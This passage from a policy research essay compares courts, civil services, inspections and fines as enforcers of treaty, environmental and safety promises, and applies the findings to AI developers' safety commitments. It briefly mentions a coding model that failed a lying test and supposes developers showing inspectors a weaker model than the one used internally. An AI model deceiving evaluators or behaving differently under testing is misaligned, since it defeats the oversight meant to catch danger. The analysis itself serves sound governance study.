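There was little evidence that good courts deter governments that torture from joining the convention. Only the money measure showed a clear effect, and only under the looser definition of torture. Powell and Staton conclude that scholars, themselves included, should be less sure that courts affect the decision to ratify. If they don't, a country could improve its courts without becoming less willing to ratify.

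More fundamentally, the study can't establish whether the treaty helped courts prevent torture. It shows that countries with strong courts torture less, whether or not they have ratified the treaty. Judges enforcing an old constitutional ban on torture would produce the same pattern.

### What a lawsuit needs

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2009) used statistical analyses and case studies to examine the effects of human rights treaties. She found that ratification leads on average to better practice on civil rights, women's rights, children's rights and torture. Foreign governments rarely enforce these treaties, so she looked for domestic pressure to comply. A treaty can put a neglected subject before the legislature, give campaigners something to organise around, and give lawyers a rule to cite in court.

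Whether people can enforce a treaty in court depends partly on the constitution. In the Netherlands a ratified treaty is part of national law and overrides any statute that conflicts with it, while in many other countries parliament must first pass a law to give it effect. People also have to know they have a claim. Women's groups in Fiji, for example, have run campaigns since the early 1990s to teach women their legal rights. Above all, the courts have to be reasonably independent, because the defendant is usually the government or one of its allies, and people don't sue if they expect to lose.

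Simmons found the largest improvements in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. This makes sense if lawsuits are part of the cause, because stable democracies have less to improve and few judges in stable autocracies will rule against the government. In a separate paper, *Civil Rights in International Law*, she concludes that treaties can influence events when politics is fluid but can't turn autocracies into liberal states. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost*, are more pessimistic about the same literature, because the most repressive governments were the main targets of these treaties and seem to be the least affected. If the benefit is greatest in countries between these extremes, a study that fits one straight line through all countries will understate what courts can do there.

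Lupu (2013), in *Best Evidence*, argues that the enforcement of human rights treaties often fails because even independent courts can't get enough evidence. Torture is hard to prove because it takes place in closed cells, the witnesses are often police officers, and criminal courts demand a high standard of proof. It is much easier to prove that a government banned a newspaper or cancelled a demonstration. Lupu found that in countries with independent courts, joining the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights improved freedom of speech, assembly, association and religion, but had no significant effect on torture, killing or political imprisonment.

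Lupu's result need not contradict Powell and Staton's, because they asked different questions. Powell and Staton compared countries with strong and weak courts, while Lupu asked what joining a treaty adds where courts are already independent. Countries with strong courts may well have less torture, for many reasons, even though joining a treaty leads to few extra convictions. Lupu's result matters a good deal for verification because a judge has to wait for someone else to produce proof, and if the proof is technical, that person needs technical skill.

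According to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Why Democracy Does Not Always Improve Human Rights*, independent courts and other democratic institutions reduce human rights abuses on average, but they stop limiting torture once a government faces violent dissent.

### What a capable civil service adds

*Mind the Gap* (Cole, 2015) tested the management school's view that treaty breaches are often inadvertent. It studied compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, using two-stage regression models to allow for the fact that countries choose whether to join. Of the dimensions of state capacity, an effective bureaucracy stood out. Countries that had one complied better with the covenant's rules on both civil and political freedoms and physical abuse, which Cole takes as support for the management school's view.

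Good administration can reduce torture because the people who torture are usually police officers and prison guards, not ministers. A minister who wants them to stop has to train them, watch them and dismiss the ones who carry on. The database that Powell and Staton used even counts deaths in custody that result from officials' negligence. They also found that stronger, more developed states tended to torture less, and suggested that professional security forces may be harder to persuade to torture.

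The best data on administration come from the European Union. Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues (2010), in *Obstinate and Inefficient*, analysed more than 6,300 violations of EU law. Powerful members broke the law most, presumably because they had less to fear from the others. Small countries with efficient bureaucracies had the best records. Efficiency also made a difference among the powerful. Britain and Italy had similar political weight in the EU, but Britain, whose bureaucracy was far more efficient, complied much better. One pair of countries proves little, though, and Britain had also negotiated exemptions from some of the rules it most disliked.

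Mbaye (2010), who studied nearly 40 years of infringements, likewise found that structural difficulties inside the member states made compliance worse. She adds, as the other studies do not, that court proceedings could overcome the reluctance of officials who could comply but didn't want to. *Why Noncompliance* (Börzel 2021) keeps both power and administrative capacity in its explanation and adds political controversy over the EU itself.

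This evidence doesn't show that administration matters more than courts. All EU members answer to the same Court of Justice, so the court can't explain why their compliance differs, however important it is. Compliance might collapse everywhere without the court, and we couldn't tell that from comparing Britain and Italy. The torture study has the opposite gap, because Powell and Staton had no measure of the quality of each country's civil service.

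### Why it is hard to rank them

A few researchers have come close to putting courts and bureaucracies into the same statistical model. Anaya-Muñoz and Murdie argued in 2021 that governments protect people well from torture and killing only when they have both accountability and state capacity. Accountability covers more than strong courts, though. *Domestic Capacity and the Implementation Gap in Regional Trade Agreements* attributes unfulfilled trade agreements to weak rule of law combined with poor infrastructure. Neither study found that courts matter more than civil services, or the reverse.

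There is a good reason why such a result is elusive. Rich, stable countries tend to have both good courts and good officials, and poor or war-torn ones tend to have neither. If two causes have a correlation of ρ, the uncertainty about the separate effect of each grows by a factor of

1 / √(1 − ρ²).

If the quality of courts and the quality of civil services have a correlation of 0.8 across countries, the margin of error for the estimated effect of each is two-thirds larger than if they were uncorrelated. A researcher would need 2.8 times as many countries to make up for this, and more than five times as many at a correlation of 0.9. The world has about 200 countries, and extra years of data help only a little because courts and ministries change slowly.

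Poor measurement makes this worse. Powell and Staton report that their money measure has correlations of only about 0.5 to 0.6 with four expert or survey-based ratings of courts and the rule of law. If all five are meant to measure the same thing, about half of the variation in a typical one is noise. Now suppose that courts and civil services matter equally and have a correlation of 0.8, and that a researcher measures the civil service perfectly but has a measure of courts that is half noise. The regression will make the civil service look more than four times as important, because its estimated effect will include much of the effect of courts. If a study finds that one matters more than the other, the reason might therefore only be that it was easier to measure.

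Most of these ratings also rest on people's opinions. An expert who thinks well of a country may rate both its judges and its officials highly, and may also be swayed by its human rights record. The State Department's reports are a particular worry because researchers use them to score both courts and torture, which could make the two look related when they aren't. This doesn't seem to have happened in the torture study, where the three measures taken from those reports gave the weakest results and the money measure, which comes from financial statistics, gave some of the strongest.

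Another problem is that researchers count only reported violations. If police in a closed country torture 200 people a year and outsiders hear about a fifth of the cases, the country has 40 on record, below Powell and Staton's threshold of 50 for systematic torture. A more open country where police torture 120 people and half the cases become known has 60 on record and counts as a systematic torturer. Phys.org's *Torture reports rose despite UN convention* (2009) describes research by Gilligan and Nesbitt, who found that reports of torture increased between 1985 and 2003 even as more countries joined the convention. They saw no sign that the convention had helped. Fariss argued in 2014 that such trends partly reflect monitors who look harder and apply stricter standards than they used to.

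This bias is less of a problem for the dispute about courts than it appears, because strong courts expose abuses, which should make a country's record look worse. Powell and Staton found that countries with strong courts had better records anyway, so the true effect could be larger than their estimate.

The EU figures have a similar weakness. Börzel (2001) pointed out that the data cover only the cases the Commission pursues, not how often members break EU law, and that the number of cases changes with the Commission's enforcement strategy. But she also found that four members accounted for up to two-thirds of all violations. Differences in reporting would have to be enormous to produce such a gap between members.

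### Promises to refrain and promises to perform

Perhaps courts and civil services help countries keep different kinds of promise. A court can enforce a promise to refrain from something by ordering the government to stop. A court order is less useful when the promise is to cut emissions or run a system of safeguards, because that work depends on civil service staff, such as engineers, whom a court can't provide.

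The torture convention offers a rough comparison, because it imposes both kinds of obligation. Members must not torture, and they must regularly report to the UN on what they have done to comply. Creamer and Simmons (2015) found that whether a government submits its reports depends heavily on what its neighbours do, its commitment to human rights and its institutional capacity. So capacity matters for reporting, as expected, and courts seem to matter for preventing torture. EU law offers similar evidence. Much of it consists of directives, which each government has to write into national law by a deadline, and efficient bureaucracies do this better.

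Other results fit this distinction less well. Cole found that good administration also improves compliance with bans on physical abuse, and Mbaye found that court proceedings can get reluctant officials to act. No study here compared the two kinds of promise directly, using the same countries and the same measures of courts and staff. The distinction therefore remains an inference, and its simple form is probably wrong.

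A treaty promise needs more administration when more people have to act for it to be kept. A ban on torture needs a lot, even though it is phrased as a promise to refrain, because thousands of police officers and guards have to obey it every day. A promise that a few people at the top can keep by making one decision needs much less. Whether they keep it depends mainly on whether they want to, and a court can change their minds.

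AI developers have promised both to withhold models that fail tests and to protect model weights from theft. A handful of executives can decide not to release a model, so a court order could be enough to enforce the first promise, provided that someone competent has run the test. Protecting weights involves many employees and systems at all hours. A judge can order a company to improve its security, but someone with the right skills still has to do the work, and someone else with similar skills has to check it.

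## How inspections, fines and lawsuits change what companies do

Governments have powers over companies that no treaty body has over governments. Inspectors can enter a factory, regulators can impose fines, and courts can order a company to hand over documents. Economists have measured the effects of some of these powers, mostly by studying pollution and workplace safety. They usually start from a calculation like the one for treaties, but add the probability that a regulator who detects a breach can prove it.

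### When breaking a promise pays

Suppose that keeping a promise costs a company c. If the company breaks the promise, there is a chance d that somebody detects the breach, which depends heavily on the inspectors' skill. There is then a chance s that a regulator or court proves the breach and punishes it. F is everything the company loses as a result, including the fine, legal fees and departing customers. A company that cares only about money keeps its promise if

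c < d × s × F.

A hypothetical developer has promised to test whether a new model could help someone make biological weapons. Testing would delay the release and cost $50 million in lost revenue. If the developer skips the test, the regulator has a 50% chance of noticing and, if it notices, a 50% chance of proving the breach, which would cost the developer $100 million. The expected loss from skipping the test is therefore $25 million, half the cost of testing, so the developer skips it. The table shows what happens when the chance of detection, the chance of proof and the size of the penalty change.

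| Situation | d | s | F ($ million) | Expected loss ($ million) | Does the developer test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 25 | No |
| Triple the penalty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 300 | 75 | Yes |
| Almost no detection | 0.001 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.05 | No |
| Almost no detection, ten times the penalty | 0.001 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.5 | No |
| Perfect detection, almost no proof | 1 | 0.01 | 300 | 3 | No |
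| Perfect detection and proof, tiny penalty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

If the regulator noticed only one skipped test in a thousand, the penalty would have to exceed $100 billion for testing to make financial sense. Even noticing every skipped test would not make testing worthwhile for the developer if the regulator could hardly ever prove a violation, or if the developer stood to lose only $1 million, the maximum fine per violation under California's SB 53.

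Doubling any of the three factors doubles the expected loss, so a government should spend its money on the one it can raise most cheaply. But d and s cannot exceed 1. From the starting point in the table, perfect detection would raise the expected loss to $50 million, which only equals the cost of the delay. F can be raised further, but a company cannot pay more than it owns, and judges are reluctant to impose penalties far out of proportion to the offence.

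The condition also treats the company as a single person who knows all three numbers. In practice, the manager who skips the test may have collected a bonus and left before the fine arrives. No company knows d or s exactly, so it has to guess them, partly from what happens to other companies.

### What inspections and fines achieved

It is hard to tell whether inspections work, because inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident. Injury rates usually fall after a bad year anyway, which makes inspections look effective. But between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Inspections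 reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and injury costs by 26 percent.

Levine (2012) told Congress that the improvement seemed to last at least five years. He and his colleagues found no sign that inspections harmed businesses, although their estimate for sales was too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 8 percent. They also could not measure how the threat of inspection affected other workplaces.

The same researchers later ran a much larger study of federal inspections, which also used a lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that it covered 13,251 unusually hazardous workplaces. Being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3 percent, or 4 percent among workplaces that inspectors visited, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The comparison probably understates the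 effect, because about a quarter of the workplaces that lost the lottery were inspected within three years anyway. Even so, it would be unwise to rely on California's 9 percent elsewhere. A small effect can still be worthwhile, since a federal inspection cost the agency about $3,400 and, if the estimate is right, prevented 0.8 serious injuries.

Neither study establishes why inspections help. Levine suggests that employers may fix the violation the inspector found, learn something from the inspector, or start paying more attention to safety. The enforcement school would expect employers to respond to the threat of a fine, and the management school would expect them to use the inspector's advice, but an ordinary inspection provides both.

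The effect of fines is easier to isolate than that of inspections, which can also involve advice. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills, which must measure their water pollution and report it every month. If the mills report honestly, regulators learn of nearly every violation. Between 1988 and 1996 the mills committed 423 violations, but regulators imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000 each, or about $2,700 per violation.

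In the year after a fine, the violation rate across the whole state fell by about two-thirds. Other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill, presumably because they had learned that their regulator was willing to punish, which raised their estimate of s. By the second year, the reduction was less than half as large. Formal orders and notices that carried no fine had no detectable effect. An extra inspection reduced violations less than an extra fine did, but the mills already had about one inspection a year, so this does not mean that a regulator could do without inspections.

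The size of the fine made surprisingly little difference. A fine 10 percent larger reduced violations by only about 1 percent more. An average fine of $2,700 per violation also seems too small to make a large mill comply, unless compliance was very cheap. Shimshack and Ward point out that a fine can also bring bad publicity and worse relations with the regulator, so the total penalty may have been much larger than the fine itself.

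A two-thirds fall is large, but violations were already rare, with only about 2 percent of mills breaking their limits in a typical month. The estimate also rests on just 24 fines. Regulators fine mills after bad spells, which might have ended anyway, but this probably explains little of the fall, because the average fine came more than five months after the violation and a mill's unusually bad spells rarely lasted more than three. It is harder to rule out that a new state government that cared more about pollution caused both the fines and the better behavior.

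Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, reviewed the wider research and found the same general pattern. Inspections and penalties reduced pollution, and they reduced later violations both at the plants regulators had targeted and at others. According to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement*, even companies that already complied cut their emissions further after regulators fined someone else. Shimshack co-wrote both the 2011 review and the paper mill study, so the two are not entirely independent. In *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, an earlier review for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Shimshack (2007) treated the effect on other plants as well established but was less sure how quickly it fades and how far it reaches.

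That effect matters because regulators can inspect so few of the businesses they oversee. *Does Environmental Deterrence Work?* counts about 168,000 federal and state environmental inspections for nearly eight million regulated entities, or one for every 48. Companies also face more than fines. In fiscal year 2011, The Regulatory Review reports, EPA enforcement led to $168 million in fines and required companies to invest about $19 billion in pollution control, and courts sent some managers to prison.

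Weak penalties may be worse than none. *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Earnhart and Friesen, 2014) studied 508 large chemical plants from 1995 to 2001. Making federal penalties either likelier or larger reduced pollution where enforcement was already strong, with likelihood having the greater effect, but was followed by more pollution where enforcement was weak. Earnhart and Friesen think that some managers comply from a sense of duty, and that a small threat of punishment leads them to see polluting as acceptable if they pay the fine. That is plausible, but regulators may also have stepped up weak enforcement because they expected pollution to get worse. The result is also hard to reconcile with the evidence from the paper mills, which responded strongly to modest fines.

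Still, the sense of duty is probably real. The average chemical plant discharged only 32 percent of what its permit allowed. Some of this is caution, because discharges vary and a plant that aims for the limit will sometimes exceed it. Some companies break rules they do not understand. Shimshack cites a survey of Danish farmers in which those who knew the rules well had compliance levels 28 percent higher than the rest, although conscientious farmers may also make more effort to learn the rules. *Environmental enforcement and compliance*, a later review by Alm and Shimshack, concludes that deterrence matters but cannot explain everything companies do.

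### Promises to self-police

AI developers' safety frameworks are promises to police themselves, like many that companies in other industries have made. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when such promises led to real improvements at American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Companies were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment.

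Those two findings seem to conflict, but close watching and explicit threats may affect a company differently. Regular inspections make it likely that someone will notice if the company does nothing. A company that makes a promise to escape punishment has already escaped it by the time it has to act. However, regulators tend to threaten companies they already suspect, so some of these companies may have been unreliable before the threat.

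Sites with poor compliance records were also less likely to keep their promises to police themselves, so such promises work worst at the companies that most need to change. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement.

Voluntary programs can look more successful than they are. Levine describes a federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) program whose members have injury rates well below the average for their industries. But companies must have a below-average rate to join and stay in. Suppose that 100 average companies adopt the program's methods and the methods do nothing. Some will have fewer injuries two years later by luck, and only those can join, so the members will appear to have improved. This selection effect also complicates research on treaties.

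### Whether penalties make companies hide problems

Fear of punishment gives companies a reason to report less and to stop looking for problems they would have to disclose. This is a serious objection to penalties for AI developers, who usually run the tests and hold the results themselves. A developer that expects a fine for every alarming result could run fewer tests.

Shimshack and Ward tested whether the paper mills hid pollution when nobody was watching. If so, the mills should have reported more violations in months when an inspector was present. They did not report more, even after recent fines. The test has weaknesses, because inspectors had to discuss their plans with managers beforehand, only about 40 percent of inspections involved sampling or biological monitoring, and a mill could have cleaned up for the visit. But employees had good reason to be honest, because anyone who deliberately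 falsified a report risked prison, while the company paid the fine for pollution.

Employers hid workplace injuries, or at least failed to record them. In the late 1980s OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Levine notes that the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled. Working conditions are unlikely to have worsened that fast. In this case penalties led companies to report more injuries, because the offence was failing to record them.

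Regulators can also encourage companies to report their own violations by charging them less if they do. The developer in the earlier example faces a one in four chance of losing $300 million if it skips its test, an expected loss of $75 million. If the regulator offered to charge $70 million to any developer that admits to skipping a test, a developer that has already skipped its test would do better to admit it. One that is still deciding would do better to run the test, which costs only $50 million. Kaplow and Shavell showed in 1994 that this approach can encourage reporting without weakening the incentive to comply.

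The penalty for a violation that a developer confesses to has to stay within limits. If it is less than the $50 million saved by skipping the test, developers will skip the test and then confess. The EPA's Audit Policy reduces or waives penalties for companies that find, disclose and fix their own violations, but it still allows the agency to recover any money they saved by breaking the rule. Even a generous discount will not persuade anyone to confess if the chance of punishment is close to zero.

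Competition authorities go further and forgive the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess. The US Justice Department made this immunity automatic in 1993 for companies that come forward before an investigation begins. Miller found in 2009 that the number of cartels discovered rose at first and then fell below its earlier level, as one would expect if the policy first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. But cartel members confess partly because they fear another member will confess first. An AI developer that skips a test on its own has no partner who could do this, though its employees might report it.

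### What courts add and what they cost

Courts can obtain evidence that a regulator doesn't know exists. In 1999 a West Virginia farmer whose cattle were dying sued the chemical company DuPont, which had a landfill beside his land. The lawsuit forced DuPont to hand over more than 100,000 pages of documents, which showed that the company had long had evidence of health risks from PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon. The farmer's lawyer, Rob Bilott, passed the evidence to the EPA, which had depended on DuPont to report such risks. The EPA accused DuPont of failing to report what it knew, and in 2005 the company agreed to pay $16.5 million without admitting liability.

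Courts can also make people testify under oath. xAI risked little when it said that its limit on lying did not apply to a coding model. In court, opposing lawyers could have asked xAI's staff whether anyone had read the rule that way before the model failed the test, and a witness who lied would have risked prosecution. A judge also has to give reasons for a decision, which other companies can read. A judgment on what OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex could also have guided the next release.

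Companies also need courts for their own protection. Suppose that a careless or hostile regulator sometimes punishes companies that have kept their promises, with probability w. Keeping a promise now costs c plus an expected wrongful penalty of w × F, so a company complies only if

c < (d × s − w) × F.

With the $300 million penalty, the developer in the example runs its test as long as the regulator never punishes the innocent. If w is 10 percent, the right-hand side falls from $75 million to $45 million, and the developer skips the test because it might be penalized either way. Earnhart and Friesen make the same point about their own model. A court that overturns mistaken penalties can therefore strengthen deterrence, as long as it doesn't overturn too many correct ones.

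Protecting companies from unfair enforcement has drawbacks. Shimshack and Ward report that, because of a Supreme Court ruling, the EPA must choose which plants to inspect by neutral criteria such as location and the time since the last visit. This stops officials from harassing a company they dislike, but it helps plants predict inspections. They read the ruling as prohibiting purely random inspections, which is hard to reconcile with OSHA's inspection lottery. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the US securities regulator cannot fine people it accuses of fraud unless they have had the chance of a jury trial. This gives the accused a more independent hearing but makes fines slower and more expensive to impose.

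Delay is the most obvious drawback. At the paper mills, fines took more than five months on average, even though the mills had reported the pollution themselves. DuPont's settlement with the EPA came six years after the farmer sued. A developer may release several models in that time. Judges can sometimes order a company to stop within days while a case continues, but whoever asks for the order usually has to show early on that they are likely to win.

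Proof is another obstacle. In most American civil cases, the plaintiff has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. A prosecutor has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. If the evidence suggests a 70 percent chance that a developer knowingly falsified a safety test, the developer could lose a civil case and still escape conviction. Higher standards of proof protect the innocent but make it less likely that violators are punished. That is why Lupu found that even independent courts did little to stop torture that nobody could prove.

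Finally, judges seldom know enough to assess technical evidence on their own. In the United States each side usually hires its own experts, and a judge or jury with no training in machine learning might have to decide which expert is right about whether a test brought out a model's full abilities. The two sides in a separate DuPont case, brought by local residents, used a better method. They jointly chose three epidemiologists to investigate whether PFOA had made people ill. The epidemiologists drew on data from about 69,000 people and reported probable links to six diseases, but did not finish until 2012. American federal judges can also appoint a neutral expert. They rarely do, and in an AI case many of the best candidates would have worked for one of the developers.

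## What technically competent inspectors add

The powers of courts and regulators are of little use if the inspectors' findings they act on are often wrong. Suppose 1,000 companies have made the same promise and 20 percent are breaking it. A mediocre inspector catches 80 percent of the breaches and wrongly accuses 10 percent of the compliant companies. That makes 160 correct accusations and 80 false ones, so 67 percent of the accusations are right. A skilled inspector catches 95 percent of the breaches and wrongly accuses 2 percent of the compliant companies. That makes 190 correct accusations and 16 false ones, so 92 percent are right.

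Almost all of the improvement comes from making fewer false accusations. If the mediocre inspector caught 95 percent of breaches but still accused 10 percent of compliant companies, only 70 percent of the accusations would be right. That share also depends on how common breaches are, because when they are rare there are many more compliant companies to accuse by mistake.

| Share of companies in breach | Mediocre inspector's accusations that are right | Skilled inspector's accusations that are right |
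|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 98% |
| 20% | 67% | 92% |
| 5% | 30% | 71% |
| 1% | 7% | 32% |

In a civil case, a claim must be more likely true than not. The mediocre inspector's finding alone would barely meet that standard if 20 percent of companies were in breach, and would fall far short if 5 percent were. Courts usually have other evidence, but the main evidence that an AI developer released a dangerous model may well be a test result, which is only as reliable as the people who ran the test. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, American federal judges have considered a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert testimony. If an inspector is wrong a third of the time, guilty companies can cite that record in their defence as easily as innocent ones can. Skilled inspectors therefore strengthen deterrence both by catching more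 breaches and by reducing the number of companies punished despite keeping their promises.

A regulator with mediocre inspectors could send a second inspector to check every accusation. If the two made their mistakes independently, 94 percent of the accusations they agreed on would be right, but they would miss 36 percent of the breaches. Inspectors who rely on the same flawed test tend to make the same mistakes, so the second visit would add much less.

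### Knowing where to look

An inspector can also improve accuracy by choosing which companies to inspect. As the table shows, the mediocre inspector is much more accurate in a group where half the companies are breaking the promise. An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, suggests that choosing well can help more than doing extra inspections.

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's environmental regulator to double inspections at some plants, on condition that a lottery decided which plants were eligible for the extra ones. A summary of the same name by J-PAL, a research network, describes the design. The trial covered 960 heavily polluting plants, of which 481 were eligible for extra inspections. Each of these was due one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another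 in each later quarter, or about three a year in total. An environmental engineer and a scientist carried out each inspection. The regulator's powers included closing a plant and cutting off its electricity and water. Yet the plants with extra inspections complied only slightly better than the other 479.

Duflo and colleagues think the extra inspections, which were assigned at random, went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. It found more extreme polluters on these visits than on the random ones. The researchers then modeled the regulator's choices and estimated that the inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. This estimate comes from simulations, so it depends on the model as well as the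 experiment.

California's random inspections reduced workplace injuries, perhaps because many hazards are cheap to fix once someone points them out. Random selection also makes it harder for officials to spare their friends. But if the Gujarat result holds elsewhere, inspections could be much less effective when regulators have to choose sites by neutral criteria, as the EPA does.

The regulator in Gujarat chose well even though it knew little about how much each plant polluted, and Duflo and colleagues estimate that better monitoring would reduce emissions. But in a later trial, researchers arranged for some of about 350 plants around the city of Surat to install devices that measured their emissions continuously, and according to IGC's *Building environmental regulation that enables growth*, the devices had no effect on emissions in the short term. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues then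 tested a market in pollution permits among plants in Surat that had the devices. Plants in the market had to hold permits for what they emitted and pay if they exceeded them, and they polluted 20 to 30 percent less than the others. Better measurement seems to have reduced emissions only once it could cost a plant money.

### What makes one inspector better than another

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives its drug-plant investigators broad guidelines and a lot of freedom in applying them. Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, in *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, an early draft of an article published in 2011, studied 14,162 inspections by 783 investigators between 1990 and 2003. After allowing for differences between plants, such as whether their products had to be sterile, they found that the strictest investigator was 44 percentage points more likely than the average one to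 report problems serious enough for the FDA to recommend sanctions.

Recent practice made investigators stricter. Those who had carried out ten inspections in the past year were 20 percentage points more likely to report serious problems than those who had carried out five. Inspections from the year before that generally made no difference, so the skill seems to fade quickly. If so, an agency can't rely on experts it keeps in reserve for the occasional big case.

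Investigators who had taken a course on sterilization were about 26 percentage points more likely to report serious problems, but those who had taken a course on active ingredients were about 33 points less likely. The second course didn't necessarily make investigators worse, because someone who understands a chemical process may realise that something odd is harmless. In the example at the start of this section, the skilled inspector also makes fewer accusations than the mediocre one, 206 compared with 240. Nobody knows how many violations the plants had, so the study can't show whether the investigators who reported less missed problems or dismissed false alarms.

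Inconsistent inspectors also create problems for honest companies. The FDA tries to vary which investigator visits a plant, so that none becomes too friendly with the managers. As a result, a plant may pass one inspection and fail the next without having changed anything. Manufacturers and investigators told Macher and colleagues that this discourages companies from improving their production methods, because a plant that keeps its old methods can at least point out that the last investigator approved them.

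Similar evidence comes from private audits of working conditions in factories that supply global brands. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one auditing company. It compared audits of the same factory by different teams. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it is unlikely to have systematically sent its best auditors to the worst factories.

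The average audit found 6.5 violations. Teams found about one more violation when their best-trained member had taken seven more of the company's courses, on subjects such as detecting falsified payrolls. More experienced teams also found more, though each extra year added less than the one before. Graduate degrees made no clear difference, but only 13 percent of teams included anyone with one, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Auditors seem to benefit from learning factories' tricks, which universities are unlikely to teach.

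Some of the skill is social. All-female teams reported about 6 percent more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams about 7 percent more. Auditors told the researchers that most factory workers were women and spoke more openly to other women. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before found 4 percent fewer violations. Short and colleagues suggest this is because returning auditors look for the same things as last time and start to see things the way the managers do.

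These differences are small, but the auditing industry has had much bigger failures. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met a respected standard for working conditions. Noticing a locked exit takes little expertise, so more training would probably not have been enough.

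More time with a company may help as well. The US Federal Reserve supervises banks through twelve regional districts, whose boundaries date from 1913. In 2014 the largest bank in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, and the largest in the St. Louis district had $26 billion. Supervisors in each district concentrate on its largest banks, so a bank that would get little attention in New York gets close attention in St. Louis. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used these differences between districts to compare similar banks that received different amounts of supervision. Banks among the largest in their district received more than twice as many hours of supervision as their size, complexity and risk would predict.

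The closely supervised banks had 15 to 25 percent lower ratios of bad loans, and their earnings were steadier. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that 20 percent more supervision reduces earnings volatility by 9 to 10 percent. The banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly, which weakens the common objection that close supervision holds companies back. But the biggest bank in a region may be safer for other reasons, such as weaker competition, and the researchers could not fully rule this out.

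The study also measured supervisors' hours, not their skill. Supervisors might make banks safer by spotting risks or by passing on good practice from other banks. They can also restrict a bank's dividends and growth if it ignores their warnings, so the results show the effect of attention from supervisors who have enforcement powers.

### Why weak agencies are hard to direct

Politicians can write what they want an agency to do into law and threaten to punish officials who disobey. *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform* (Huber and McCarty, 2004) uses a mathematical model to show that this works badly when officials lack the ability to comply, because officials who are likely to fail anyway have less reason to try.

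As a simplified example, suppose that trying to follow the law burdens an official by 3 units, through effort or giving up a policy she prefers. In a capable agency, an official who tries to comply succeeds 95 percent of the time, and one who doesn't try complies by luck 5 percent of the time. In a weak agency, the figures are 60 and 40 percent. Courts or other overseers penalize officials who don't comply. The table shows how much trying reduces an official's expected penalty. She will try only if the reduction is more than 3 units.

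| | Weak oversight (penalty of 3) | Strong oversight (penalty of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak agency | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Capable agency | 2.7 | 9.0 |

The official tries only if the agency is capable and oversight is strong. If a government starts with neither, improving only the courts or only hiring better staff changes nothing. Huber and McCarty conclude that politicians in such countries have little incentive to reform either the bureaucracy or institutions such as courts. A penalty above 15 would make officials in the weak agency try, but 40 percent of those who did their best would also be punished, and few good people would want the job.

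This is a theoretical result about countries with weak civil services, and the threshold would be less sharp than in these numbers. Still, a legislature might make the same mistake with an AI regulator. It could require the regulator to assess whether models are dangerous, fund too few people who can do this, and respond to the poor results with stricter instructions.

### Inspectors who can report but not punish

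The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an example of what expert inspectors can achieve without the power to punish. Most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the agency checks that they are keeping the promise. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari). If it finds a breach, its board can only report the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the agency's role as essentially providing information.

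Countries had to declare their nuclear material, and nuclear inspectors measured it, sealed containers and installed cameras to make sure none went missing. Baker explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that for a long time this system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite regular inspections. Some of the secret work took place in buildings that inspectors never entered at Tuwaitha, a research centre they visited about twice a year. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country, and within months they had uncovered most of the program.

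So before the war, the inspectors lacked access more than skill. AI testers could have the same problem if a developer showed them the model it planned to release while its own staff used a more capable one.

Governments responded by strengthening the system, and many countries have since agreed to additional rules that make it much easier for the agency to investigate undeclared sites. Baker finds no known major failures under these rules. That is encouraging, but the rules have faced few serious tests, and nobody would know about a secret program that the inspectors missed. The countries that accepted the rules were probably also less likely to seek a bomb, because a government that plans to build one has good reason to refuse them.

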